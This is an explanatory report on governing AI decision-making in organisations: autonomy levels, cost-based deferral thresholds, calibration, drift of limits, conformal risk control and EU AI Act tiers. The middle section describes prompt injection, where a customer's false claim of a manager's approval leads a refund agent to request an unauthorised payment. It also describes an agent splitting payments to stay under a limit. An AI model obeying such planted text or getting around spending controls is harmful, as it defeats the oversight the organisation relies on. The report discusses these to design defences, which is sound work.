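# Setting and controlling the limits of what AI may decide in organisations

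## What an automation policy has to settle

An automation policy is an organisation's written rules for what an AI system may do on its own, what it may do only after a person approves, and what it may not do at all. An organisation needs one as soon as it connects a model, the trained software that reads a case and produces an answer, to its working systems. The need is greater with an agent, an AI system that carries out several steps using software tools. An agent can look up an order, check the delivery record and send a payment without human involvement. The policy must also specify who can stop or overrule the system and how the rules may be changed.

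### Advising, proposing and acting

A model that advises gives a person information for a decision, which the person then makes and carries out. A model that proposes prepares a complete decision and waits for approval. A model that acts carries out its decision itself, and people find out afterwards only if they check. In a shop that handles refunds, an advising model might note that a parcel seems to have arrived late, a proposing model might fill in a $340 refund with an "approve" button, and an acting model might pay the $340 into the customer's account itself.

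Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles and set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine performs the whole task without help or direction. At the levels between, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if a person approves, carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time, or acts first and reports later. Approval and veto look alike on a screen, but if the reviewer is absent, a payment system that requires approval makes no payments, while one that only allows a veto makes all of them.

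A single number for a whole task hides differences between its parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the $340 refund, the agent fetches the order record and compares the dates without help. It then recommends a decision, but makes the payment only after a person clicks. An organisation can change the level of one function without changing the others.

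Parasuraman and his co-authors judged a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who work in it, and only then by the reliability of the automation and the severity of its consequences. This order makes sense because, as they point out, automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who used to decide refunds and now checks an agent's proposals has a different job with a new risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

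Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, turned the scale round and named each level after the role left to the user:

- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
- As a consultant, the user supplies feedback and preferences while the agent leads. There may be no way to take control directly.
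- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The consultant and approver roles are the hardest pair to tell apart. Feng and his co-authors illustrate all five levels with an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should look like, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already picked and asks for a yes. Asking only for approval saves effort, but it makes what they call rubber stamping more likely, where a disengaged user approves things without really considering them.

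Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An organisation can therefore limit an agent by taking a tool away or by requiring a person to approve its use.

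Feng and colleagues define the *user* as whoever issues the initial request. For a refund that is the customer, so a retailer has to reassign the roles to its own staff before they are useful. Other scales use the same words for different parties. The comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that "consultant" is a role of the AI on one scale, where it contributes only when a human invokes it, and a role of the user on another, where the agent takes the initiative. "Operator" marks the lowest level of autonomy for Feng and colleagues, because the user operates. It marks the highest level on the ladder that an executive of the software company Basware describes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, because there the agent operates. A policy that says only "operator level" could mean either extreme, so it is safer to write down who does what.

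Researchers also dispute whether levels are worth having. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* criticises the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and recommends thinking about the degree of control instead. For example, a driver who can choose whether to use automated parking has gained automation and kept control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and question how well the levels predict anything. Both objections are fair, but a retailer can still use levels as a vocabulary for stating what it has decided. It should not expect them to predict how many more errors will get through when it drops an approval step.

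### The refund agent and its policy entry

Suppose a retailer gives an AI agent the 10,000 refund requests it receives each month. The agent decides requests for up to $200 alone if its confidence score (a number from 0 to 1 showing how likely its answer is to be right) reaches a set value. If the score is lower, the case goes to a person. For requests above $200 and up to $2,000, the agent proposes a decision and a person approves it. A person decides all requests above $2,000 and any request in which anyone alleges fraud.

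In Feng et al.'s terms, staff are close to observers in the lowest band, approvers in the middle one and operators in the highest. The agent and its model are the same in all three. The retailer's policy entry might read as follows, with all names and figures illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read order, payment and delivery records. Grant or refuse refunds of up to $200 per order. Draft proposals for refunds above $200 and up to $2,000. |
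| Forbidden actions | Pay more than $200 on one order without a recorded approval. Propose or decide anything above $2,000 or where anyone alleges fraud. Pay to a new card or account. Edit customer records. Pass its authority to another agent. |
| Tools | Read-only access to the order system; the refund function of the payment system; the staff queue. |
| Owner | Head of customer service. |
| Threshold | Confidence of 0.90, as a starting figure, for decisions without a person. |
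| Model version | The supplier's version dated 15 June 2026, requested by name. |
| Who may stop it | Any refund reviewer on shift. Only the owner may restart it. |
| Review date | 15 January 2027, or earlier if the model, the tools or the bands change. |

In the first line, "decide" covers refusing a refund as well as paying it, a choice that is easy to miss. A wrong refusal costs the customer money, and the customer, unlike the retailer, has no dashboard that would show the error.

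### The terms and how they depend on each other

The lines on actions and tools make up the *automation scope*, the written list of which decisions and actions a model may take, in which cases and with which tools. A *decision right* is the authority to make, approve, veto or reverse a given kind of decision. Somebody must hold these rights for each item in the scope, and different people may hold different ones. For example, the agent decides on a $150 refund and a supervisor can reverse the decision, while a $900 refund needs the reviewer's approval.

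Scope and independence are separate questions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates them with its own scale of independence, on which an agent may observe, propose, act after approval, act alone within set limits, or act and delegate part of its authority to other agents. Scope limits can apply even to an agent that only proposes. The retailer, for example, does not let its agent draft a proposal above $2,000, because the reviewer would see the draft before anything else.

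A *risk tier* is a class of decisions that share the same controls because their possible harm is similar. The three bands are the retailer's tiers, and it has sorted them mostly by money. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, sort whole agents instead, on twelve dimensions that include action authority, reversibility and "blast radius", the number of people a failure could reach. Each dimension scores 1, 2 or 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, so that one grave risk cannot vanish in an average. (The scheme does compute an average as well. By its stated rules the average never changes the result: an agent whose dimensions all score 1 averages 1, and any 2 already makes it medium.)

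On a plain reading, that rubric puts the refund agent in the high tier because it can execute payments, whether the refund is $15 or $1,500. This is sensible for controls that an agent either has or lacks, such as outside validation or an off-switch, but it doesn't help decide which refunds a person should see. Supervisors and legislators also have their own tiers, which an organisation cannot change.

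A *threshold* is a numerical limit that determines whether a case is automated or sent to a person. The refund agent has money thresholds of $200 and $2,000 and a confidence threshold of 0.90, which the retailer should replace with a figure calculated from the costs of errors and reviews. *Escalation* means passing a case from the model to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. A *checkpoint* is a point in the workflow where the model must wait for a person's approval. An *escalation right* is the recognised power of a reviewer, operator or affected person to halt, overrule or contest a model's decision, even when no rule has triggered escalation.

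*Change control* is the rule that a change must be proposed, tested, approved, recorded and reversible before it takes effect. The organisation keeps an *approved baseline*, which is the last fully reviewed scope, thresholds and model version, so that people can tell what a change departs from.

These terms are closely linked, so changing one can change the others. Suppose the owner raises the $200 limit to $500. The agent's scope grows, because it may now make decisions that it could only propose before, and reviewers lose the right to approve refunds between $200 and $500. The lowest risk tier now includes errors up to two and a half times as large, under controls that the retailer chose for smaller ones. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a $450 refund has to rely on the right to escalate, because a reviewer no longer has to approve the decision. If change control covers "changes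 to scope" but treats numbers as settings, all of this happens without a review of the change.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the system

The retailer can put the $200 limit in two places. One is the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each case, which could include "Never refund more than $200 without approval." The other is the payment system.

If the refund limit is set only in the prompt, the model receives it as text, along with the customer's message and the order record. The customer may write that a manager has already agreed to $900. The model may accept this claim, lose track of the limit, or misread a currency, and then produce a structured request to the refund function with an order number and the sum of 900. The surrounding software carries out the request. If the agent's account in the payment system can pay any amount, no other check stops the mistaken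 refund.

When the limit is set in the payment system, that system checks which account sent the request and compares the sum with that account's limit. Since 900 exceeds 200, it looks for a recorded approval of this order and this amount by someone authorised to give it. It finds none, so it rejects the request and puts the case in the staff queue. Nothing the customer writes can alter the comparison, because the payment system never reads the message.

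*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources, focusing on the moment when an agent calls a tool. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that the principles they apply are old ones from computer security. *Least privilege* means that a program gets only the permissions its task requires, and *complete mediation* means that the system checks every access at the point of use. Agents differ from earlier programs because the component that chooses the action takes in text from strangers. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in an email or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them with the authority of the person it works for. Surapani and colleagues therefore do not trust the model by default and call for a check on every action it proposes. They also judge, from the literature rather than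 a survey of companies, that few documented deployments reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and leave it open to challenge.

The Basware executive in TechRadar also concludes from practice that "instructions are not a control". His example is an invoice agent that may need to read a supplier's record but should have no permission to change the bank details on it. His company has an interest in selling governed automation, but the argument does not depend on his authority.

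Permissions have limits too. A payment system can compare two sums, but it cannot check whether the vase arrived broken, so judgements within the $200 band still depend on the model and its prompt. Permissions can only partly enforce the fraud rule. If the agent decides whether a message alleges fraud, the ban on handling fraud cases depends on the agent reading the message correctly. The retailer can make the ban more reliable by letting staff flag an account for fraud and having the payment system block any payment the agent tries to make to it, but this doesn't cover allegations that nobody has flagged yet.

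Small payments can also add up to more than the limit. An agent that may pay $200 per request could settle a $1,900 claim in ten requests of $190, each within the rules. The entry above therefore sets the limit per order, but the agent could still pay a customer with ten orders up to the limit on each one. Liu and colleagues score harm that accumulates in this way as a separate dimension.

### How limits slip

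A policy that is right when the owner signs it can be wrong six months later. *Scope creep* is the spread of a model to decisions or uses it was never approved for. For example, the support team likes the refund agent and starts sending it warranty claims as well. *Threshold drift* is a gradual change in what a threshold lets through, either because someone moved the number in small steps or because the model or the cases changed while the number stayed the same. For example, a manager lowers the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 and later to 0.85 to clear a holiday backlog, and each step looks too small to need a review.

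A *vendor model update* is a supplier's change to a model that the organisation uses but does not control. After such an update, the retailer's model scores one kind of damage claim at 0.93 instead of 0.86, so the agent now pays claims that used to go to a reviewer, although the retailer has not changed its policy. The usual defence is a *pinned version*, a dated model version that the customer requests by name so that a newer one does not replace it automatically. When the retailer does move to a newer version, it has to look for *negative flips*, cases the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, which can be numerous even when average accuracy improves. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate. If a change to the model, the tools or the environment invalidates the certificate,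 the developer must renew it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can help predict whether limits like these will work. The retailer can calculate where to set its threshold from the cost of a wrong refund, the cost of a review, and the accuracy of the agent and the reviewer. But it has to get those figures elsewhere, and if they are inaccurate, the result will be precise but wrong. Laws, standards and supervisors' guidance establish what an organisation must do or should document, but they are not evidence that organisations comply or that compliance prevents bad refunds.

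Experiments are the best evidence on causes. If a researcher shows the agent's proposal to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and that half misses more errors, the proposal is the likely reason. The effect may be different for a tired reviewer working through a real queue. Tests of model updates are narrower still. The retailer can run the old and new versions on the same cases to find the negative flips, which are the cases that only the new version gets wrong, but it learns nothing about the kinds of request it left out.

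Usage data are valuable because they come from real work, but they are hard to interpret. If a reviewer approves 98% of proposals, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped looking. Interviews and surveys can help distinguish the two, as far as people remember what they did and are willing to admit it. Case reports prove that a failure can happen and sometimes document every step that led to it. They cannot show how often it happens, because organisations publish few of their failures and hardly anything about periods when nothing went wrong.

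## How to calculate when a model should decide and when a person should

The retailer's confidence threshold of 0.90 was only a starting figure. To replace it, the retailer has to compare its expected loss when the agent decides a request alone with its expected spending and loss when a person decides.

### The cost rule

Let p be the true probability that the agent's decision is right, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and r the reviewer's error rate. If the agent decides, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If a person decides, the retailer pays c whatever happens and loses L in a share r of cases, so the expected cost is c + rL. Automation is cheaper when

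(1 − p)L < c + rL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives p > 1 − r − c/L, and the right-hand side is the threshold. With a review cost of $6, it takes these values:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| $2,000 | 0.997 | 0.977 |

An accuracy of 0.90 is too low to automate the decision on a $200 refund. At that accuracy, an automated decision costs $20 on average, while a review by someone who errs 2% of the time costs $10 ($6 for the work and $4 for the errors).

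Most requests in the lowest band are for less than $200, and the threshold is lower when a mistake costs less. If a mistake costs $40, the threshold is 0.83, and if it costs $5, a $6 review is never worth buying. The retailer can therefore calculate a threshold for each case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a similar version of the rule, in which the cost of passing a case on varies from case to case. L can also differ from the refund, since a wrong refusal may lose the retailer a customer.

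This reasoning dates from Chow (1957), which assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in designing a machine to recognise characters. Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine answers only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of a rejection's weight to an error's weight. For the retailer, a rejection is a review, and the ratio is c/L + r.

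To apply the rule, the retailer mainly needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a fraction of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

Chow also showed how errors increase as people review fewer cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, which is the fraction above. In the refund example, when the threshold is 0.95, the next case that the agent takes over from a reviewer has a 5% chance of going wrong, however low the agent's average error rate is.

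The average error rate is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Suppose the agent decides 7,000 requests a month and makes 70 errors. A manager then lowers the threshold so that the agent decides 200 more requests, of which it gets 7% wrong. The overall error rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%, and few people would notice. Yet each added request now costs $14 on average, when a review would have cost $10.

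### Reviewer error and high stakes

For a $200 mistake, the review fee lowers the threshold by 3 percentage points and the reviewer's errors lower it by 2. For a $2,000 mistake, the fee lowers it by only 0.3 points, while the errors still lower it by 2. As L grows, the fee's effect shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1 − r, so the agent only has to be about as accurate as the reviewer. Cutting the reviewer's error rate from 2% to 1% then saves an average of $20 on each $2,000 case, more than three times the review fee.

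Under this formula, the more a retailer overworks its reviewers, and the more errors they make as a result, the stronger the case for automation becomes. If they start making errors in 5% of cases, the threshold for a $200 mistake drops from 0.95 to 0.92. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the agent only with the reviewers as they are, and leaves out the option of giving them more time.

The rule also treats r as fixed, which suits a reviewer who decides from scratch, but in the retailer's middle band reviewers check the agent's proposals. Suppose they miss 40% of wrong proposals and never overturn a right one. At p = 0.95 their error rate is still 2% (40% of 5%), and the threshold for a $200 mistake is still 0.95. For a $2,000 mistake, the threshold rises from 0.977 to 0.995, because better proposals leave fewer errors for the reviewer to miss. If reviewers also overturn 1% of right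 proposals, it falls back to about 0.979. The retailer therefore needs both rates, which it can get only from experiments or its own tests.

### When the sum does not decide

Expected cost turns a small chance of a very bad outcome into a modest average. This works for refunds, because a retailer that wrongly refuses a customer $150 can pay it later. It works badly for a false report of fraud that spreads to other companies, because nobody can reliably undo it. An organisation can assign such cases a very high loss, L, but if it can't estimate the harm at all, it is more honest to forbid the automated decision.

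The calculation also doesn't apply when the law requires a person to decide, whatever the review would cost. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) treats law and rights as constraints on the choice, so a decision that breaks them is ruled out however much it would save.

The cost rule may send reviewers more cases than they can handle, for example 2,500 requests a month when they can review only 1,500. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases sent to reviewers below a set limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a simpler method, which ranks cases by confidence and sends a fixed percentage, those with the lowest confidence,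 to reviewers.

When refunds differ in size, the retailer should rank requests by how much a review would save, not by confidence alone. A $60 request at p = 0.90 has an expected cost of $6 if automated and $7.20 if reviewed. A $200 request at p = 0.94 has an expected cost of $12 if automated and $10 if reviewed. Only the second request is worth reviewing, because a review saves $2 even though the agent is more likely to be right about it.

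### Why the score must be calibrated

These calculations all use p, the true probability that the agent is right, but the retailer only has the agent's score. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that about 97% of decisions scored 0.97 are correct. A language model can write "97% certain" without being right 97% of the time, so somebody has to check the number against the results.

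Suppose the scores were calibrated until the supplier updated the model. Before the update, a case scoring 0.97 cost $6 to automate and $10 to review. The agent still scores such cases 0.97 but now gets only 93% of them right, so automating one costs $14. Because the score is above the unchanged threshold of 0.95, the agent keeps deciding these cases. If 3,000 requests a month score about 0.97, automating them goes from saving $12,000 a month to losing $12,000.

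Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer and reported better results on remote-sensing images. The retailer could likewise set one threshold for granting refunds and a higher one for refusing them, which would also reflect the different costs of wrongly granting and wrongly refusing a refund.

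Hendrickx and colleagues recommend a method by Tortorella for scores that have been estimated from data. It uses the ROC curve, which plots how many true cases a model catches against how many false alarms it raises as the cut-off moves. The retailer takes cases with known answers, counts the errors at each possible cut-off and chooses the cut-off whose errors cost least. The method works even if all the scores are too high, as long as they put cases in the right order, but the retailer must count again after a model update.

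The count needs a fairly large sample. If a person checks 300 requests that scored about 0.97 and finds 279 correct decisions, the estimated accuracy is 93%, plus or minus about 3 points. That is enough to reject the reported 97%, but not quite enough to show that accuracy has fallen below 95%. With 1,000 requests, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points, so an estimate of 93% would be enough to show this.

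### Drift by small steps

A person can also move the threshold. Suppose the policy calls for a full review of any "material" change and defines this as one point or more, or 0.01 on the score. A manager then cuts the threshold by half a point five times in a year. For a $200 mistake, with reviews still costing $10, the results are:

| Threshold | Change from last setting | Change from approved baseline | Expected cost of automating a case at the threshold |
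|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | none | none | $10 |
| 0.945 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | $11 |
| 0.940 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | $12 |
| 0.935 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | $13 |
| 0.930 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | $14 |
| 0.925 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | $15 |

Every cut passes the one-point test. Together the cuts raise the error rate the retailer tolerates at the threshold from 5% to 7.5%, an increase nobody has approved. The test fails because it compares each setting only with the one before, so ten steps of just under one point each can add up to almost ten points.

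The remedy is a *cumulative limit*, which measures every change from the approved baseline. Under a one-point cumulative limit, the cut to 0.945 goes through and the cut to 0.940 triggers a full review. However many steps the manager takes, the total movement without review stays below one point. This works only if nothing but a full review can reset the baseline. If every minor approval resets it, each change is again measured only from the previous setting.

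Points are also a misleading unit near the top of the scale. A cut from 0.95 to 0.945 raises the tolerated error rate from 5% to 5.5%, but the same size of cut from 0.997 to 0.992 raises it from 0.3% to 0.8%. It is better to express the limit as a proportion of the tolerated error rate. A limit of one tenth would allow a cut of half a point at 0.95 and only 0.03 points at 0.997.

Separate limits on each setting can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $220 and cuts the threshold from 0.95 to 0.945. Each change alone raises the largest expected loss on an automated case by 10%, but together they raise it from $10 to $12.10, or by 21%. Limits on settings also would not catch the model update described above, because it changed no setting. The retailer therefore also needs cumulative limits on results, such as the share of requests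 that the agent decides alone and the error rate among them. The retailer can easily count the share, but the error rate is harder to measure.

### Finding errors that nobody checks

The retailer gets a second opinion on a request only when a reviewer decides it. The records therefore contain corrections only for cases below the threshold and almost no evidence about the cases above it. Complaints fill part of the gap, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

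The retailer usually doesn't know whether an automated refund was right, which also limits the use of thresholds that adjust themselves. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems for continuous streams of data that move the threshold after each right or wrong prediction. These systems need to find out quickly whether each prediction was right.

A random audit supplies the missing information. Software picks a random sample of the requests that the agent decided alone, and a person decides each one again without seeing the agent's answer. The sample must be random because a manager who picks the cases can avoid the doubtful ones, even unintentionally.

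By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that limit is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At $6 a review, the audit costs $1,800. A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule also shows how much evidence a high threshold needs. To show that the error rate is below 5%, the retailer needs 60 cases with no errors. To show that it is below 0.3%, the figure when a mistake costs $2,000 and the reviewer is perfect, it needs 1,000. The cases must come from the part of the range being tested. A sample of all automated requests consists mostly of easy ones, so the retailer should draw extra cases from just above the threshold, where a loosened setting or a miscalibrated score causes mistakes.

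Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor who is wrong 2% of the time will disagree with a perfect agent in about six of 300 cases, so a second person should settle disagreements before anyone counts them as the agent's errors.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses one error rate for all reviews, although reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Suppose they misjudge 12% of claims about broken electronics, which they see only in photographs, and the agent misjudges 10%. If a mistake costs $200, the expected cost per claim is $20 with automation and $30 with review. A retailer that used the reviewers' overall error rate of 2% would estimate the cost of review at $10 and send these claims to reviewers, even though they misjudge more of them than the agent does.

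*Learning to defer* trains a model to take such differences into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) set up a system in which the model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker. The training loss is the model's loss on cases it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on cases it passes on, with an optional penalty for each case passed on. The model learns to pass on the cases that the decision-maker is likely to handle better. Madras and colleagues proved that the older reject option is a special case, in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every case.

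For example, a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should pass such cases to a doctor only if the doctor is better at recognising them. If the doctor is even worse, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

The researchers tested the method on simulated decision-makers who were accurate, heavily biased or inconsistent. They used partly synthetic data because real records of decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. Deferring made the combined system more accurate, less biased or both. However, the method assumes that the decision-maker's behaviour stays the same, and a real reviewer may behave differently once the queue contains only difficult cases.

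In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly trained a classifier to give answers and a rejector to decide whether to defer to an expert. The combined system's error count is hard to minimise directly, so they minimised a smoother substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. They proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best possible rule for deferring.

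An organisation has limited data and a limited choice of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this loss and several that extend it lack a stronger guarantee, so minimising them may fail to find a perfect solution even if the permitted class of models contains one.

The data requirement is the larger obstacle for the retailer. Training requires the right answers and samples of the reviewers' decisions, but reviewers have decided only the requests that reached them. To learn how they would handle the others, the retailer must send them some at random, and it can also use the audit sample for this. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites newer research that addresses missing expert decisions, workload limits and data that change over time.

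Deferring to people can also cause groups of customers to be treated differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) warns that a system designed without regard to fairness may worsen existing biases. If reviewers distrust claims written in poor English and the agent's confidence on those claims is often low, a rule based only on total cost may keep sending the claims to those reviewers.

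### Conformal risk control

The cost rule finds the threshold with the lowest cost but does not guarantee a particular error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) introduced a method that lets the organisation choose the risk it will accept, then finds a threshold that keeps the expected risk at or below that level.

Suppose the retailer accepts that 1% of all requests may be both automated and wrong. It takes 999 past requests with known answers and counts, for each possible threshold, how many the agent would have decided alone and got wrong. It then picks the lowest threshold at which this count is at most nine. The limit is nine because the method allows for the worst result on the next request, which would bring the total to ten errors in 1,000, or 1%. The method does not need a calibrated score or any assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

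It does need some other conditions:

- The old requests and the next one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A holiday rush or a new kind of fraud violates this.
- The model must stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly that the method holds the prediction model fixed, so a vendor update ends the guarantee until the retailer repeats the calculation.
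- The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

The last condition holds for the share of all requests that are automated and wrong, because a stricter threshold can only take decisions away from the agent. It can fail for the error rate among automated requests, which most managers would ask about, because a stricter threshold may remove proportionally more right decisions than wrong ones. If the agent decides only 20% of requests, and 1% of all requests are automated and wrong, then 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong.

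Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this condition the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, meaning roughly that adding or removing one past case barely affects the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees without the condition when there are enough past cases relative to the number of thresholds being compared. It also covers some changes in the mix of cases by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones.

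Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is an average over both the possible samples of past cases and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%, and customers with unusual claims may fare worse than others. The retailer still has to choose the 1% itself by weighing costs.

### Where recent schemes get their cut-offs

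Several papers from 2026 offer companies a complete formula for deciding what to automate. A company should ask whether a formula's cut-offs are derived from costs, fitted to outcomes or assumed. Three of these formulas contain useful derivations, but none has cut-offs fitted to real outcomes.

Sarker's rule automates a decision only if confidence is at least 0.75, the authority of the supporting sources is at least 0.70, and impact multiplied by the chance of error is at most 0.10, among other conditions. The impact test compares (1 − p)L with a threshold, as the cost rule does. But Sarker assumes the threshold of 0.10, whereas the cost rule would calculate it from the cost and quality of review. Another formula in the paper includes a review cost, but as written it sends more cases to review when review becomes more expensive, whereas the cost rule would send fewer.

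Sarker tested the routing on 200 simulated sets of 10,000 decisions each. At the same level of automation, the error rate was 8.8%, compared with 12.3% when the routing used only the model's confidence. The simulation generated errors from the same combined confidence score that the routing used, which guaranteed that the score was calibrated and gave it an advantage. The simulation did not model what human reviewers would do. Sarker acknowledges that the parameters need calibration and that the results are not evidence of performance in production.

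*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the Santander AI Lab, assesses whole job roles. A role must show a net benefit of at least 15% and score below 0.70 on each of four risks, including loss of expertise and exposure to regulation. These thresholds are informed assumptions. An appendix describes them as "derived" from regulation, the difficulty of reversing harm and a robustness analysis, but according to the limitations section, internal experts agreed on all the parameters and nobody had optimised them against real outcomes.

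In the robustness analysis, the results for three of the four example roles changed only when the deciding threshold rose by at least 14%, and no shift changed the result for the fourth. This shows that the examples lie well away from the cut-offs, but not whether 0.70 is the right value for a cut-off.

The scheme does account for accumulation. A role that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each separate test but fails an overall limit of 0.60, so a person must supervise the work. Another check issues a warning when automated steps take up at least 80% of the working time in a whole process, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in that process. Like the cumulative limit, these checks can catch a total that nobody would have approved all at once, although their numbers are assumptions too.

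Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, come closest to deriving a cut-off. They multiply the chance of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm and by the average size of the harm, then add the costs of automation and oversight. The best level of automation is the point at which a small increase would add as much expected harm as it saves in costs. This condition follows from their assumptions, including that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, and their inputs are illustrative.

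In the paper's example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, 3% of them involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures get through, for an expected loss of $1,275,000. The paper assumes that only 15% get through with human review, which costs $100,000 and reduces the expected loss to $225,000. This large saving depends on reviewers catching 85% of failures, for which the paper gives no evidence. But review would cover its cost even if it raised the share caught only from 15% to about 22%, because each additional percentage point saves $15,000.

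## How laws and supervisors sort AI uses into risk tiers

The retailer's three bands sort refunds mainly by amount. Legislators and supervisors mostly use other criteria, such as the area of life a system is used in, its effect on a person, whether its actions can be undone, and how much it does without human involvement. So the same refund agent can fall into a lenient class under one scheme and a strict one under another.

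Rules also differ on whether human review affects a system's class. Under some, a system avoids the strict class if a person properly reviews its output. Others set the class first and make human review one of the duties that come with it.

These texts show what organisations must or should do, not what works.

### The EU AI Act: tiers by area of use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Under Article 6, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, such as certain medical devices. The second covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education,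 employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

Within each area, Annex III covers only the uses it lists. Under essential services, for example, it lists judging eligibility for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. The amount of money involved doesn't matter, so the list includes a system that assesses a person for a €300 loan but not one that approves a €2 million payment to a supplier.

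Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
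- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a company has much less to gain by calling such a system preparatory. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or financial situation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company. X0PA's agents score and rank candidates, while recruiters decide on shortlisting and final selection. In the EU, that product would be high-risk even though people make the decisions, because recruitment is on the list and ranking candidates on their personal data is profiling.

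The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, build in logging, and test its accuracy and security. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

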